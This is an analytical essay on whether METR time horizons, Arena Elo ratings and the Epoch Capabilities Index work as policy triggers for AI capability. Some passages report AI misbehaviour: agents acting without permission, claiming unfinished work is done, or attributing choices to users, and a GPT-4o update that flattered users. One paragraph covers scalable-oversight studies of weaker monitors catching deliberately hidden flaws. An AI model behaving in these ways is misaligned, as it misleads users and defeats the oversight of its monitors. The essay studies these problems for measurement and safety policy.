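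The function f is a spline, a smooth curve made from several pieces joined end to end. Nguyen and Fithian required only that it never fall as tasks get longer. Every model shares the same f, so it describes how human time relates to difficulty for AI in general. METR had tried splines before without improving its predictions, and Nguyen and Fithian think this was probably because it fitted a separate spline for each model.

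Their second version uses item response theory. Each task's difficulty combines f with an amount shared by the task's family and an amount specific to the task, so two 20-minute tasks can differ in difficulty. This version estimates from the data how closely related the tasks in a family are, instead of weighting them by METR's rule of thumb. It also accounts for the tendency of repeated runs to agree.

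To compare the methods fairly, Nguyen and Fithian divided the task families into five groups, fitted each method on four of them and predicted the results on the fifth. They repeated this until each group had been left out once. They scored the predictions in 12 ways, and both of their methods beat METR's best alternative on all 12. The evidence is strong only when all the models are pooled, because for most individual models the difference could be due to chance.

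Because the curve is so flat in that stretch, a model with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly better than one with a 4-minute horizon on tasks of any length. On METR's logarithmic chart, this small difference appears as nearly two doublings.

The models most affected have horizons of 2 to 15 minutes and mostly date from the GPT-4 era. For some of them, the new estimate is outside METR's 95% interval. METR's intervals reflect how much the estimate depends on the particular tasks and runs, but not the possibility that the curve has the wrong shape. If it does, the true value can easily be outside the interval.

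The old and new methods give nearly the same results for the strongest models, so the flat stretch has little effect on a level trigger set at several hours today. The risk is greater for a rate trigger that compares one leading model with the next. In 2023 and 2024, as the best horizons rose from a few minutes to more than half an hour, a modest gain in ability could have set off such a trigger because of the scale. METR's usual method would not reveal another flat stretch among longer tasks, because it always fits a straight line.

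Nguyen and Fithian treat this as a question of construct validity, or how well a measure reflects the ability it is meant to measure. They list five conditions for it: (1) the tasks are representative of real ones, (2) one number for each task and one for each model are enough to describe the results, (3) the human times are accurate and mean the same thing across tasks, (4) longer tasks are harder for AI, and (5) equal steps in length are equal steps in difficulty. They assume the first three and test only the last two, so their broadly favourable verdict on METR's software tasks depends on assumptions that other critics dispute.

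The fourth condition doesn't hold everywhere. When METR tried the method on questions about videos, the time humans needed was only weakly related to whether AI succeeded. Mertens and colleagues, whom Nguyen and Fithian cite, also found a weak relationship across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A government that wanted a time-horizon trigger for, say, office work would first have to check whether longer office tasks are harder for AI.

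### Is the risk of failure constant during a task?

Another dispute concerns how models fail over the course of a task. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord noticed that METR's data fitted a simple rule, in which a model has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with length measured by how long the task takes a human. The 50% time horizon is then like the half-life in radioactive decay, and the chance of success on a task of length t is 2^(−t/h), where h is the horizon.

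This rule and METR's logistic curve give the same 50% horizon, because both take it from the data, but they differ at other success rates. A model with a half-life of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours, compared with 70 minutes on METR's curve for Opus 4.6, and a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes, compared with 19 seconds.

The success rates of recent models fall more gradually with task length than they would if the risk of failure stayed constant throughout a task. In February 2026 Ord changed his mind and concluded that the longer a model has worked on a task without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next hour.

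*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that average success rates can make the risk of failure seem to fall during a task when it is actually constant. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of getting through each hour without failing, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The average success rate is 50% on one-hour tasks and 41% on two-hour tasks (the average of 81% and 1%). If every task had the same constant risk, the two-hour rate would be 25%. The actual rate is higher because almost all the two-hour successes come from easy tasks, not because the risk falls after the first hour.

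Zhao proves more generally that no curve of the kind METR fits can rule out a risk that rises during each task, however precise the data. Repeated runs can help, though. If the risk is constant, two successful one-hour runs of the same task expose the model to as much risk as one two-hour run, so the chance of succeeding twice at one hour should equal the chance of succeeding once at two hours. In the example, both are 41%. Succeeding twice at one hour is more likely than succeeding once at two hours if the risk rises during a task, and less likely if the risk falls.

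This test gives no sign of a falling risk in METR's data. Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría's calculation that the horizon for succeeding four times in a row is 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than for succeeding once. A constant risk would make it four times shorter. For the five strongest models in METR's original data, Zhao's confidence intervals point to a rising risk, even when he compares only runs from different batches. The newer data are less clear. The intervals point to a rising risk for three of the five models that Zhao could test this way, but for none of the ten strongest models when he used only tasks with measured human times.

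These results depend on several assumptions that Zhao says the data can't verify, including that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones. Even a firm result would have two possible explanations. Mistakes might build up as a model works, or longer tasks might be harder for AI in a way that the time humans take doesn't capture. Telling these apart would require testing models on the same task cut to several lengths.

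This argument matters for triggers based on very high reliability, but not for those based on the 50% horizon. The two curves for Opus 4.6 give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of more than 30.

### METR's November 2026 update

On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next set of results, with a new suite called TH2. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that TH2 adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work.

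*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures come partly from a report in The Information. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon grows about tenfold each year, compared with a little over threefold at the original estimate of seven months.

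The safer conclusion is that fast growth has continued at about the pace METR had already measured, rather than accelerated again. The estimated doubling time fell from 4.3 months in January to 3.6 in November, but 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is within the 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for METR's January estimate of 131 days for models since 2023. It is also longer than the January estimate of 89 days for models since 2024. METR has also changed the tasks again, and the last such change was enough to shorten the doubling time.

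The new suite also gives a first indication of how accurate Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026 were. A working week, or about 40 hours, is near the top of the range she gave in January and well below the 100 hours she guessed in March, after the result for Opus 4.6. With about a month of the year left, her first forecast looks too low and her revision too high, although she made both with the old suite in mind.

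The reliability of the 40-hour figure depends on the human completion times behind it. If METR's estimates for week-long tasks are no better than those for the old suite, the systematic error that ErnestScribbler describes would mean the true figure could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The longer tasks have raised the level at which the suite saturates, but they don't make it cheaper to measure how long people take.

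### Judgment and messy work

The November update also covers tasks that call for judgment, chosen because they matter for automating AI research. In one, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its own researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often argued that benchmarks overstate AI's usefulness, told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised and welcomed the more creative tests.

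A plausible reason for the gap is that reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can for most code and mathematics. It is harder to use when success is vague or takes months to confirm, such as when a researcher chooses what to work on next. Software can score every task in METR's original suite, so the suite measures the kind of work that developers can most easily train models to do. Progress on that kind of work may be well ahead of progress on other kinds.

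Whether a time horizon measured on checkable tasks makes a reliable trigger depends on the danger. A long horizon on these tasks is a relevant warning about hacking, where success is obvious. Fully automated AI research would also need good judgment about which experiments to run. A time-horizon trigger for automated research could fire early, because models would pass the threshold while people were still making the important choices.

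Tests on real work support the same conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own daily work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that rank highest on its capabilities index.

The most direct challenge to time horizons comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which compares projected horizons at 80% success with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI. The projection for 1 September is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. This puts the real horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. Comparing the same models on both sides still leaves gaps of 33 and 41 times.

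Part of the gap comes from the projection. The 26.7-hour figure comes from converting scores on Epoch AI's index into horizons, not from a METR measurement, and it seems high compared with METR's own results. The 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 was about a tenth of its 50% horizon. If the same were true of GPT-6 Astra, a 50% horizon of 40 hours would mean an 80% horizon of about 4 hours, which is 20 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

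Familiarity with the work could explain much of the remaining difference. METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its own maintainers. If OpenAI's figures refer to employees who know their own systems, the same gap would turn 12 minutes into between one and three and a half hours for a contractor. This is a rough calculation from a tiny experiment, but it suggests that the two sets of figures conflict much less than a ratio of 133 implies. It would still be a mistake to read METR's hours as those of an experienced employee.

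METR says in its answers to common questions that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. One reason is that its contractors were unfamiliar with the work. METR also points out that horizons probably vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work, and that most jobs involve other people and goals that software can't score. Models performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

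METR argues in its defence that the growth trend applies more generally than the horizon lengths themselves. It found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from different starting horizons. If messy work inside companies follows the same trend, a trigger could use METR's chart, adjusted for AI's lag on that work. Someone who wanted to act when AI can do a day of an experienced employee's work would then set the threshold at perhaps a week or a month on METR's scale.

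Naam also disputes the trend. He argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than expected from METR's chart, so the gap is widening and no fixed adjustment would work. Those four months cover only about one doubling on METR's trend, too short a period to settle the matter.

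## Elo-style ratings from head-to-head comparisons

Elo-style ratings need neither an answer key nor measurements of how long people take on tasks, which are METR's biggest expense. A judge sees two models' answers to the same request and picks the better one, and a statistical method turns many such choices into one rating per model. A stronger model can always win more often, so the ratings have no maximum.

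### From wins to ratings

The usual method comes from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, two statisticians who published it in 1952. Their model gives each competitor a positive number, its strength, and assumes that A beats B with probability

strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

A competitor with three times its opponent's strength therefore wins 75% of the time. Chess ratings, which take their name from the physicist Arpad Elo, put strength on a logarithmic scale. If d is A's rating minus B's, the chance that A wins is

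P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 100-point lead means winning 64% of the time, a 400-point lead means 91%, and an 800-point lead means 99%. Elo uses the same logistic curve as METR and Epoch AI, but in different units. One unit of log-odds equals 174 points, and every 120 points doubles the odds of winning.

Chess federations update ratings after each game by adding K × (result − P), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and P is the probability of winning predicted from the current ratings. If K is 20, beating an equal gains a player 10 points, and beating someone 400 points weaker gains less than 2. Another method takes all the results at once and finds the ratings that make them most likely. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) compares the two approaches. Game-by-game ratings adapt when the competitors or conditions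 change, but they never settle on a final value. Ratings from a single fit settle on the true values if those are fixed, but can't adapt to changes. The single fit suits AI models better than chess players because a released model doesn't improve with practice.

### How Arena turns votes into ratings

The best-known ratings of this kind come from Arena, a company that began in 2023 as a research project called Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A visitor to its website types a request, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for one. The site then shows the models' names, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before that count. The company makes its money by selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses.

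On 22 November, Arena's (2026) main text leaderboard had 9.2 million votes on 427 models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points.

Arena discards some votes before it calculates ratings. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a limit on repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of votes, and a filter for users who try to make a model reveal its name, which removes less than 4%. Another filter removes people whose voting patterns look arbitrary. Arena then fits the Bradley-Terry model, giving less weight to pairings that occur often.

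The weighting addresses a known weakness of Bradley-Terry rankings, which can be less accurate when some models have far more comparisons than others. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports this result from a test in which researchers gave several rating systems part of two sets of votes and compared the rankings with win rates in the rest. Arena introduced its current weights the same month, and they widened its confidence intervals.

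In May 2026 Arena also changed where its votes come from. It had been interrupting 10% of ordinary one-model chats to show the user two competing answers, and it began counting those votes. They brought two new biases. Users favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the model they had been chatting with. Arena corrects for both by adding terms to the formula:

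log-odds that A wins = (rating of A − rating of B)/174 + bias terms

Estimating the bias terms and the ratings together keeps a model from getting credit for wins that are due to its position on the screen. This corrects only for biases that somebody has noticed.

### Precision falls as the gap grows

The scale may have no top, but a lopsided contest provides little information. If one model wins a share p of n votes against another, the standard error of the gap between their ratings is 174/√(np(1−p)). With 1,000 votes:

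| Rating gap | Stronger model wins | Expected losses in 1,000 | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 500 | 11 |
| 100 | 64% | 360 | 11 |
| 400 | 91% | 91 | 19 |
| 800 | 99% | 10 | 55 |
| 1,200 | 99.9% | 1 | 174 |

At a gap of 1,200 points, the estimate depends on whether the stronger model happens to lose once, twice or not at all.

New opponents restore the precision, as new tasks do for a benchmark. Suppose two models are 800 points apart and a third is halfway between them. With 1,000 votes comparing the two directly, the estimated gap has a standard error of 55 points. Splitting those votes evenly between comparisons of each model with the third reduces the error to 38 points. A steady supply of slightly better models therefore keeps the top of the scale measurable.

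That only helps if voters can tell the models apart. Gemini 4 Carbon leads Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, by just 24 points, so the formula predicts that people would prefer the newer model 53% of the time. Over roughly the same nine months, METR's time horizon more than tripled, from 12 hours to about a working week. Arena describes the text leaderboard as a ranking for "everyday chat". One likely reason for the small gap is that everyday requests are rarely hard enough to reveal differences between the best models. If so, the ratings are limited by a shortage of hard tasks, even though the public supplies an unlimited number of tasks.

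Slow rating growth also means that a given error represents more months of progress. At 24 points in nine months, a standard error of 11 points is equivalent to four months. Popular models have smaller errors because they collect more votes. In an example published with *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's public rating software, Gemini 2.5 Pro has a standard error of 3.3 points, or about five weeks at the same pace. Harder prompts would help too. In November 2025 Arena added a leaderboard based on the most expert-level 5.5% of prompts, which separates models more sharply.

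### Why 1,600 points is a poor threshold

If a government promised to act when a model reached 1,600 points, adding 300 points to every rating could trigger that promise without changing any prediction, because the formula uses only the differences between ratings. The zero point is a choice, and it varies even within one company. An example in LMArena's software gives Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,124 points, while Granite 4.1 8B, a much weaker model, has 1,305 on the live leaderboard of November 2026.

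The set of models changes as well. Arena (2026) listed 422 models on 18 November and 427 four days later. If the Bradley-Terry model were exactly right, new entrants wouldn't affect the gap between two existing models. In practice the gap depends on what people ask. The votes Arena added in May come from longer conversations, with harder prompts and more coding. If harder prompts favour the stronger of two models, its lead grows even though neither model has changed.

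A score measured against the average competitor is even worse for a trigger. In June 2026 Arena launched a separate leaderboard for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Instead of using head-to-head votes, Arena assigns models to users' sessions at random and records signals such as complaints, failed commands and whether the user marked the task as done. A model's score is its improvement over a baseline, typically the average of all available models. If every new model beat that average by the same margin and then joined it, the average would rise without limit, but each new model would get the same score. A trigger set above that score would never fire, however capable the models became.

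According to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, which reposts the company's announcements, Arena fixed this on 18 November by anchoring agent scores to a set of established models, so that the scores don't fall when the average changes. Anchoring doesn't stop signals from saturating, though. The same update dropped one signal, calls to tools that don't exist, because the leading models now rarely make that mistake.

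The people who set a trigger could use the same remedy by keeping a named reference model in the pool permanently. The model should have open weights, so that anyone can download and run it. A developer could withdraw a model that is available only online. The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* requires developers to keep a listed model available for only 30 days, and Arena itself retires older models.

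However, a single reference model becomes less useful as models improve, because a win rate against it can't exceed 100% and so has all the problems of a benchmark near its ceiling. A ladder of reference models, each close enough in ability to the next for a fair contest, avoids this. Errors build up slowly along the ladder, so ten steps with a standard error of 11 points each give a total standard error of about 35 points.

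Even with reference models, a public rating mostly appears after a model's release, so a trigger that is supposed to delay the release can't depend on it. Arena lists only models that are publicly available or will be within two weeks, and it shares the results of earlier private tests only with the developer. The developer would have to commit to acting on those private results.

### Putting human experts in the pool

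People can serve as the reference too. A rating equal to a human expert's is easier to interpret than a rating of 1,600, and it doesn't depend on which models are in the pool.

OpenAI's GDPval, published in September 2025, is close to this. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks from 44 occupations, along with their own finished work. Other experts then compared that work with a model's, without knowing which was which. The best model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2. These rates correspond to Elo ratings 17 points below the professionals and 155 points above them, respectively, although counting every tie as a win overstates the models' ratings.

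Expert judges are expensive, so Artificial Analysis built a version called GDPval-AA, in which an AI model picks the winner and the results become Elo-style ratings. But in September 2026 Arena reported that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. A developer whose model is also the judge could cross a threshold early because of this bias alone.

A human reference, like any other, stops being informative once models beat it almost every time. The best chess programs are now so far ahead of the best human players that we would learn almost nothing from matches between them, and the programs' ratings come from games against each other. A human expert in the pool would be most useful for a trigger at or somewhat above human level, where models still lose fairly often.

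### Pleasing the voters

People often prefer longer answers with more formatting. When Arena's team tested a correction for style in 2024, length had by far the largest effect. With the correction, GPT-4o mini fell in the rankings and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The correction works like the one for screen position, but it is harder to justify because the extra content in a longer answer sometimes makes it better. It also doesn't suit every use. Arena left it out of its search leaderboard in August 2025 after finding that style affects votes differently there.

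Developers can train for what voters like. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that came near the top of the leaderboard, but it released a different version to the public. Arena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison 2025). LMArena's software example, based on votes released that July, ranks the experimental version ninth, just ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the November 2026 leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 Flash is 161st and the public version of Maverick is 260th. Some of that difference may come from style, which the software example doesn't correct for.

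Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went well beyond Meta. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. They estimated that Google received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When they trained a model on Arena data, its win rate on a related test rose by 112% in relative terms.

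Arena replied that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases, so companies can't just report their best test result. Willison thought this missed the point, because a company can still test dozens of variants, release the winner and leave the other scores unpublished.

Both have a point, because picking the best of 27 variants raises a score in two ways. The first is luck. If all 27 were equally good and each had 1,000 votes against opponents of the same strength, the best would appear about 22 points better than average by chance, which is almost the whole gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Opus 4.6. Arena's current policy removes much of this effect by marking a score as preliminary until the released model has collected enough fresh votes. The second is that voters may like some variants more than others. The policy still lets companies test several variants, and fresh votes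 preserve the advantage of picking the one voters like most.

Arena's research supports the claim about training data, at least for images. In October 2026 Arena trained an open image generator on five million of its votes, which moved it up to second place on the live leaderboard. The same technique could presumably be used to lower a model's rating. Developers want high ratings today, but if a high rating brought restrictions, a developer could enter a duller version of its model, or none at all.

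### Close rankings and circular results

Triggers based on rank are especially fragile because a few votes can reorder two nearly tied models while hardly changing the gap between their ratings. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that removing two of about 57,000 votes could change which model came first on Chatbot Arena, because the top two were nearly tied. This is a worst case, since they searched for the most damaging votes to remove.

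Arena now publishes a range of ranks for each model. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the lower end of its own. In the software example, OpenAI's o3 is fourth, but its range among the ten models shown is second to ninth. If a commitment applied to "the top three models", OpenAI would be unsure whether it covered o3.

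The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent circular results, however many votes are collected. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. The model gives all three the same rating and predicts 50% for each contest instead of 60%. Circular results can happen when models have different strengths, such as one that writes well and another that codes well. Mild circularity does little damage to a broad ranking, but it matters more for a ladder of reference models, which relies on gaps adding up. If B is 100 points above A and C is 100 above B, then C should beat A as often as a 200-point lead implies.

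### Predicting agent performance from chat ratings

A rating with an arbitrary zero could still be useful if it predicted something that matters. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) used Arena ratings to forecast benchmark scores, fitting a straight line from a model's release date to its rating and then an S-curve from its rating to its score. The ratings were attractive partly because they were public for almost every leading model.

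They tested this on 38 models and six benchmarks by fitting the method to older models and predicting newer ones. They compared Elo with PC-1, the single combination of benchmark scores that best captures how models differ, and with having no middle step. The table shows the typical error for leading models, in percentage points of benchmark score:

| Middle step | Starting from release date | Starting from training compute |
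|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Elo | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| PC-1 | 8.2 | 10.5 |

Using Elo as an intermediate step reduced the error by about a quarter when forecasting from release dates, but increased it by two-thirds when forecasting from compute. This inconsistency probably reflects the small number of leading models, and Pimpale and colleagues warn that some of their test periods were only two months long. The tests give moderate support for using Elo over short periods and none for using it years ahead.

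Their forecasts for agents had a wide spread. They expected the best systems to score 87% in January 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. Anthropic had reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the forecast was a little high but within the typical error. They expected models to match human experts around December 2026 on RE-Bench, the machine-learning research tasks that METR also uses, but the 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide to plan a safety measure around.

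A chat rating also does not reflect much of what determines an agent's abilities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the SWE-bench tasks with the simple scaffold that Pimpale and colleagues wrote, and 62% with the best public one, but its Arena rating was the same with both. A trigger based on the rating would not respond to this improvement in scaffolds, which nearly doubled the share of these tasks the model solved.

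The link between chat ratings and other abilities may also have weakened since then. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra rank highest on Epoch AI's capabilities index, but on the text leaderboard of 22 November, Fable 5.2 is eighth, one point below the much older Opus 4.6. No OpenAI model is in the top 15, although Astra joined the leaderboard on 19 November, according to Releasebot. GPT-5 is 113th, below its predecessor GPT-4.5, which is 96th.

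### Which dangers a contest can reveal

A vote shows which answer someone preferred, which is poor evidence about most of the dangers that concern governments, because few voters ask for help with a biological weapon and fewer could judge whether the help was any good. Safeguards can also give a more capable model a lower rating, because a model that refuses a request will usually lose to one that answers it, regardless of what either could do without its safeguards.

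Voters also miss dangerous behaviour in their own sessions. In October 2026 Arena began rating agents on how often they act without permission, claim to have finished work they haven't done, or attribute choices to users that the users never made. At first it relied on user complaints to find these failures, but the next month it switched to having AI judges from several companies review whole sessions. Arena explained that users are sometimes unaware of unauthorised actions, according to text reproduced by Releasebot. Measured failure rates generally rose after the change, by enough to have set off a trigger tied to them.

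Preference votes are most relevant to manipulation, since they measure how well a model pleases people. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, although people had liked it in comparison tests before the release. But a model can get a high rating by flattering people or by giving better answers, and the rating doesn't show which. A better measure of manipulation would be a contest in which models tried to change people's minds about factual questions whose answers the testers knew.

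Contests with objective winners avoid most of these problems. On Codeforces, a website for programming competitions, hidden tests decide whether a solution works, and the large pool of human competitors makes it possible to compare a model's rating with people's. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a Codeforces rating of 2,727 for o3, a level that very few people reach. Computer security also suits this format. If one model attacks a system and another defends it, the winner depends on whether the attacker gets in, and the difference in their ratings predicts how often the attacker will succeed.

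An Elo rating has no meaning on its own, but some safety strategies depend only on the difference between two ratings, such as the gap between an AI and the weaker, more trusted AI that monitors it. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this gap with four games between a model and its overseer. They estimated that an overseer 400 points weaker would succeed 52% of the time in a debate, 14% in the party game Mafia, 10% in finding a flaw deliberately hidden in code, and 9% in a wargame. A developer that relies on monitoring could set its trigger at a maximum gap, which would stay meaningful as both models improved.

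The 400-point gap in that study is a gap in general ability, which Engels and colleagues took from Arena ratings, so it carries the biases of those ratings. The results also differ too much between games for one gap to suit every kind of oversight. A developer would do better to measure the gap in the game that most resembles its own monitoring. The hidden-flaw game needs no votes, because the testers know where the flaw is.

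## The Epoch Capabilities Index and the joining of many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts the capability of each AI model and the difficulty of each benchmark on one scale. Chess websites often do much the same with players and puzzles, counting each attempt at a puzzle as a game that the player wins or loses. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index covers 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI runs some of the tests itself and collects other scores from developers and public leaderboards, so the index needs neither voters nor paid experts.

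### How two benchmarks become one scale

The method is based on item response theory, which can compare students who took different exams. If some students took both exams, their marks show how much harder one was than the other. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied this idea to AI with the equation

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when C equals D. Software searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores. Item response theory normally uses the answers to individual questions, but Ho and colleagues used each benchmark's average score because many developers publish nothing more detailed.

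Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. An older model scores 73% on the first and 12% on the second, which are log-odds of 1 and −2, so the second benchmark must be 3 units harder. If we set the first one's difficulty to 0, the second one's is 3 and the model's capability is 1. A newer model scores 98% and 73%. Its 73% puts its capability 1 unit above the second benchmark's difficulty, at 4. The equation predicts that a model with that capability will score 98% on the first benchmark, which matches the newer model's score.

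The first benchmark is nearly saturated and adds little to the newer model's estimate. On that benchmark alone, a score of 97% would put the model at 3.5 and a score of 99% would put it at 4.6, whereas a one-point change on the second benchmark moves the estimate by only about 0.05. The second benchmark can also be used to place a model that was never tested on the first, which is how the index compares models with no tests in common.

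Real benchmarks have different slopes. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index's scale, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model has to gain about 35 points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. The best models have recently gained about 14 points a year, so they cross that range in about a year on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML.

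The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all while halving every slope. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (released in June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (released in August 2025) at 150. A model that scores 170 is therefore as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

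Epoch AI uses Bayesian statistics to estimate a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope together. For each model, it publishes the mean capability estimate and a 90% credible interval, which has a 90% chance of containing the true value if the statistical assumptions are right. The two reference models have no interval because their scores are fixed by definition, and all other intervals are relative to those two scores.

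In Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5 points, with an interval of 159.3 to 165.8, or roughly three months of progress in either direction. Whether and when a trigger set at 160 points fires would depend on how it handles this uncertainty. If it used the central estimates, GPT-5.5 Pro would have fired it in April 2026. If it used the upper end of the interval, GPT-5.4 Pro would have fired it in March. If it required the whole interval to be above 160, no model in the data would have fired it.

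### Is the index saturation-proof?

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* described the index as "saturation-proof". The description is fair for comparisons between old and new models, because a model that scores zero on today's hardest tests can still be compared with one that gets full marks on the old tests, through the models in between.

This is less true of comparisons among the newest models. Without the harder benchmark in the example, models with capabilities of 4 and 5 could be compared only by their scores on the easier one, which would be 98.2% and 99.3%. The equation sets no maximum capability, but the index can't accurately measure capabilities far beyond its hardest benchmark.

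Hard benchmarks soon become too easy for leading models. FrontierMath Tier 4, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, was among the hardest in Ho and colleagues' ranking and one of the index's most useful tests for leading models. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, scored below 10% on it, and Claude Fable 5 scored 88% the following June, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* then reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98%. Within about a year, the benchmark could barely distinguish between leading models.

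Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. This excludes models whose results are all on the flat parts of the curve. But a model that scored above 90% on nearly every benchmark would get no index score, so a trigger based on the index couldn't fire for it. The missing score would at least be obvious, whereas it is easy to overlook how little evidence is behind a precise-looking number.

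New benchmarks must also overlap with old ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is under a fifth of the possible combinations. Suppose the latest models all score 99% on the old tests and between 20% and 60% on a new one, and nobody runs earlier models on the new test. The new test would rank the latest models well, but their distance from earlier models would be very uncertain. To keep the scale intact, someone must therefore run older models on new tests or write tests that older models can partly solve.

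The first results on a new benchmark can be misleading too. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because almost all the scores were near zero, where the curve is flat. The first model to do well on such a test might therefore get too high a capability score, which would fall as more results came in.

A model's score can also change without any new results for that model, because Epoch AI estimates all the scores together. In one analysis of data up to December 2025, Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro 154.0 points and GPT-5.2 152.0. By September 2026 the figures were 153.1 and 153.3, putting GPT-5.2 ahead. The earlier analysis included some older models, which may explain part of the change. A trigger set at 153 would have applied only to Gemini 3 Pro in the first version, but to both models in the second. Such a trigger should specify which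 version of the index counts, or whether a later revision can undo a crossing.

### The acceleration of 2024

The index's most important result so far is that progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. In the best fit, the lines meet on 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, which is 1.85 times as fast.

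Two lines fitted better than one even after a penalty for the extra complexity, and did so in 80% to 90% of resampled datasets. The size and date of the change are much less certain. The 90% interval runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

Epoch AI connects the change with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, five months after the estimated break. The method may explain the gap, because it fits lines that have to meet and so can't represent a sudden jump. A jump in September could pull the meeting point to an earlier date.

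Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allowed for such a jump. It compared eight curves, from a single straight line to a hyperbola, on four measures of capability. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions against the following six months of data, then moved the cutoff forward and repeated the test. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, best described the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks overall. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

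However, several curves with continuing acceleration did about as well as two straight lines on individual measures. Two straight lines imply that the speed-up happened once and is over, while an exponential or a hyperbola implies that it is still going on. The data therefore give good evidence that progress accelerated but can't show whether to expect a rate trigger to fire again.

The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. That may be because models get only five attempts at each WeirdML task and can't use outside tools, while developers have recently trained them for different conditions. The WeirdML data also covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared. But the other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning best, and Epoch AI accepts that the acceleration may be less general than it appears from the headline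 figures.

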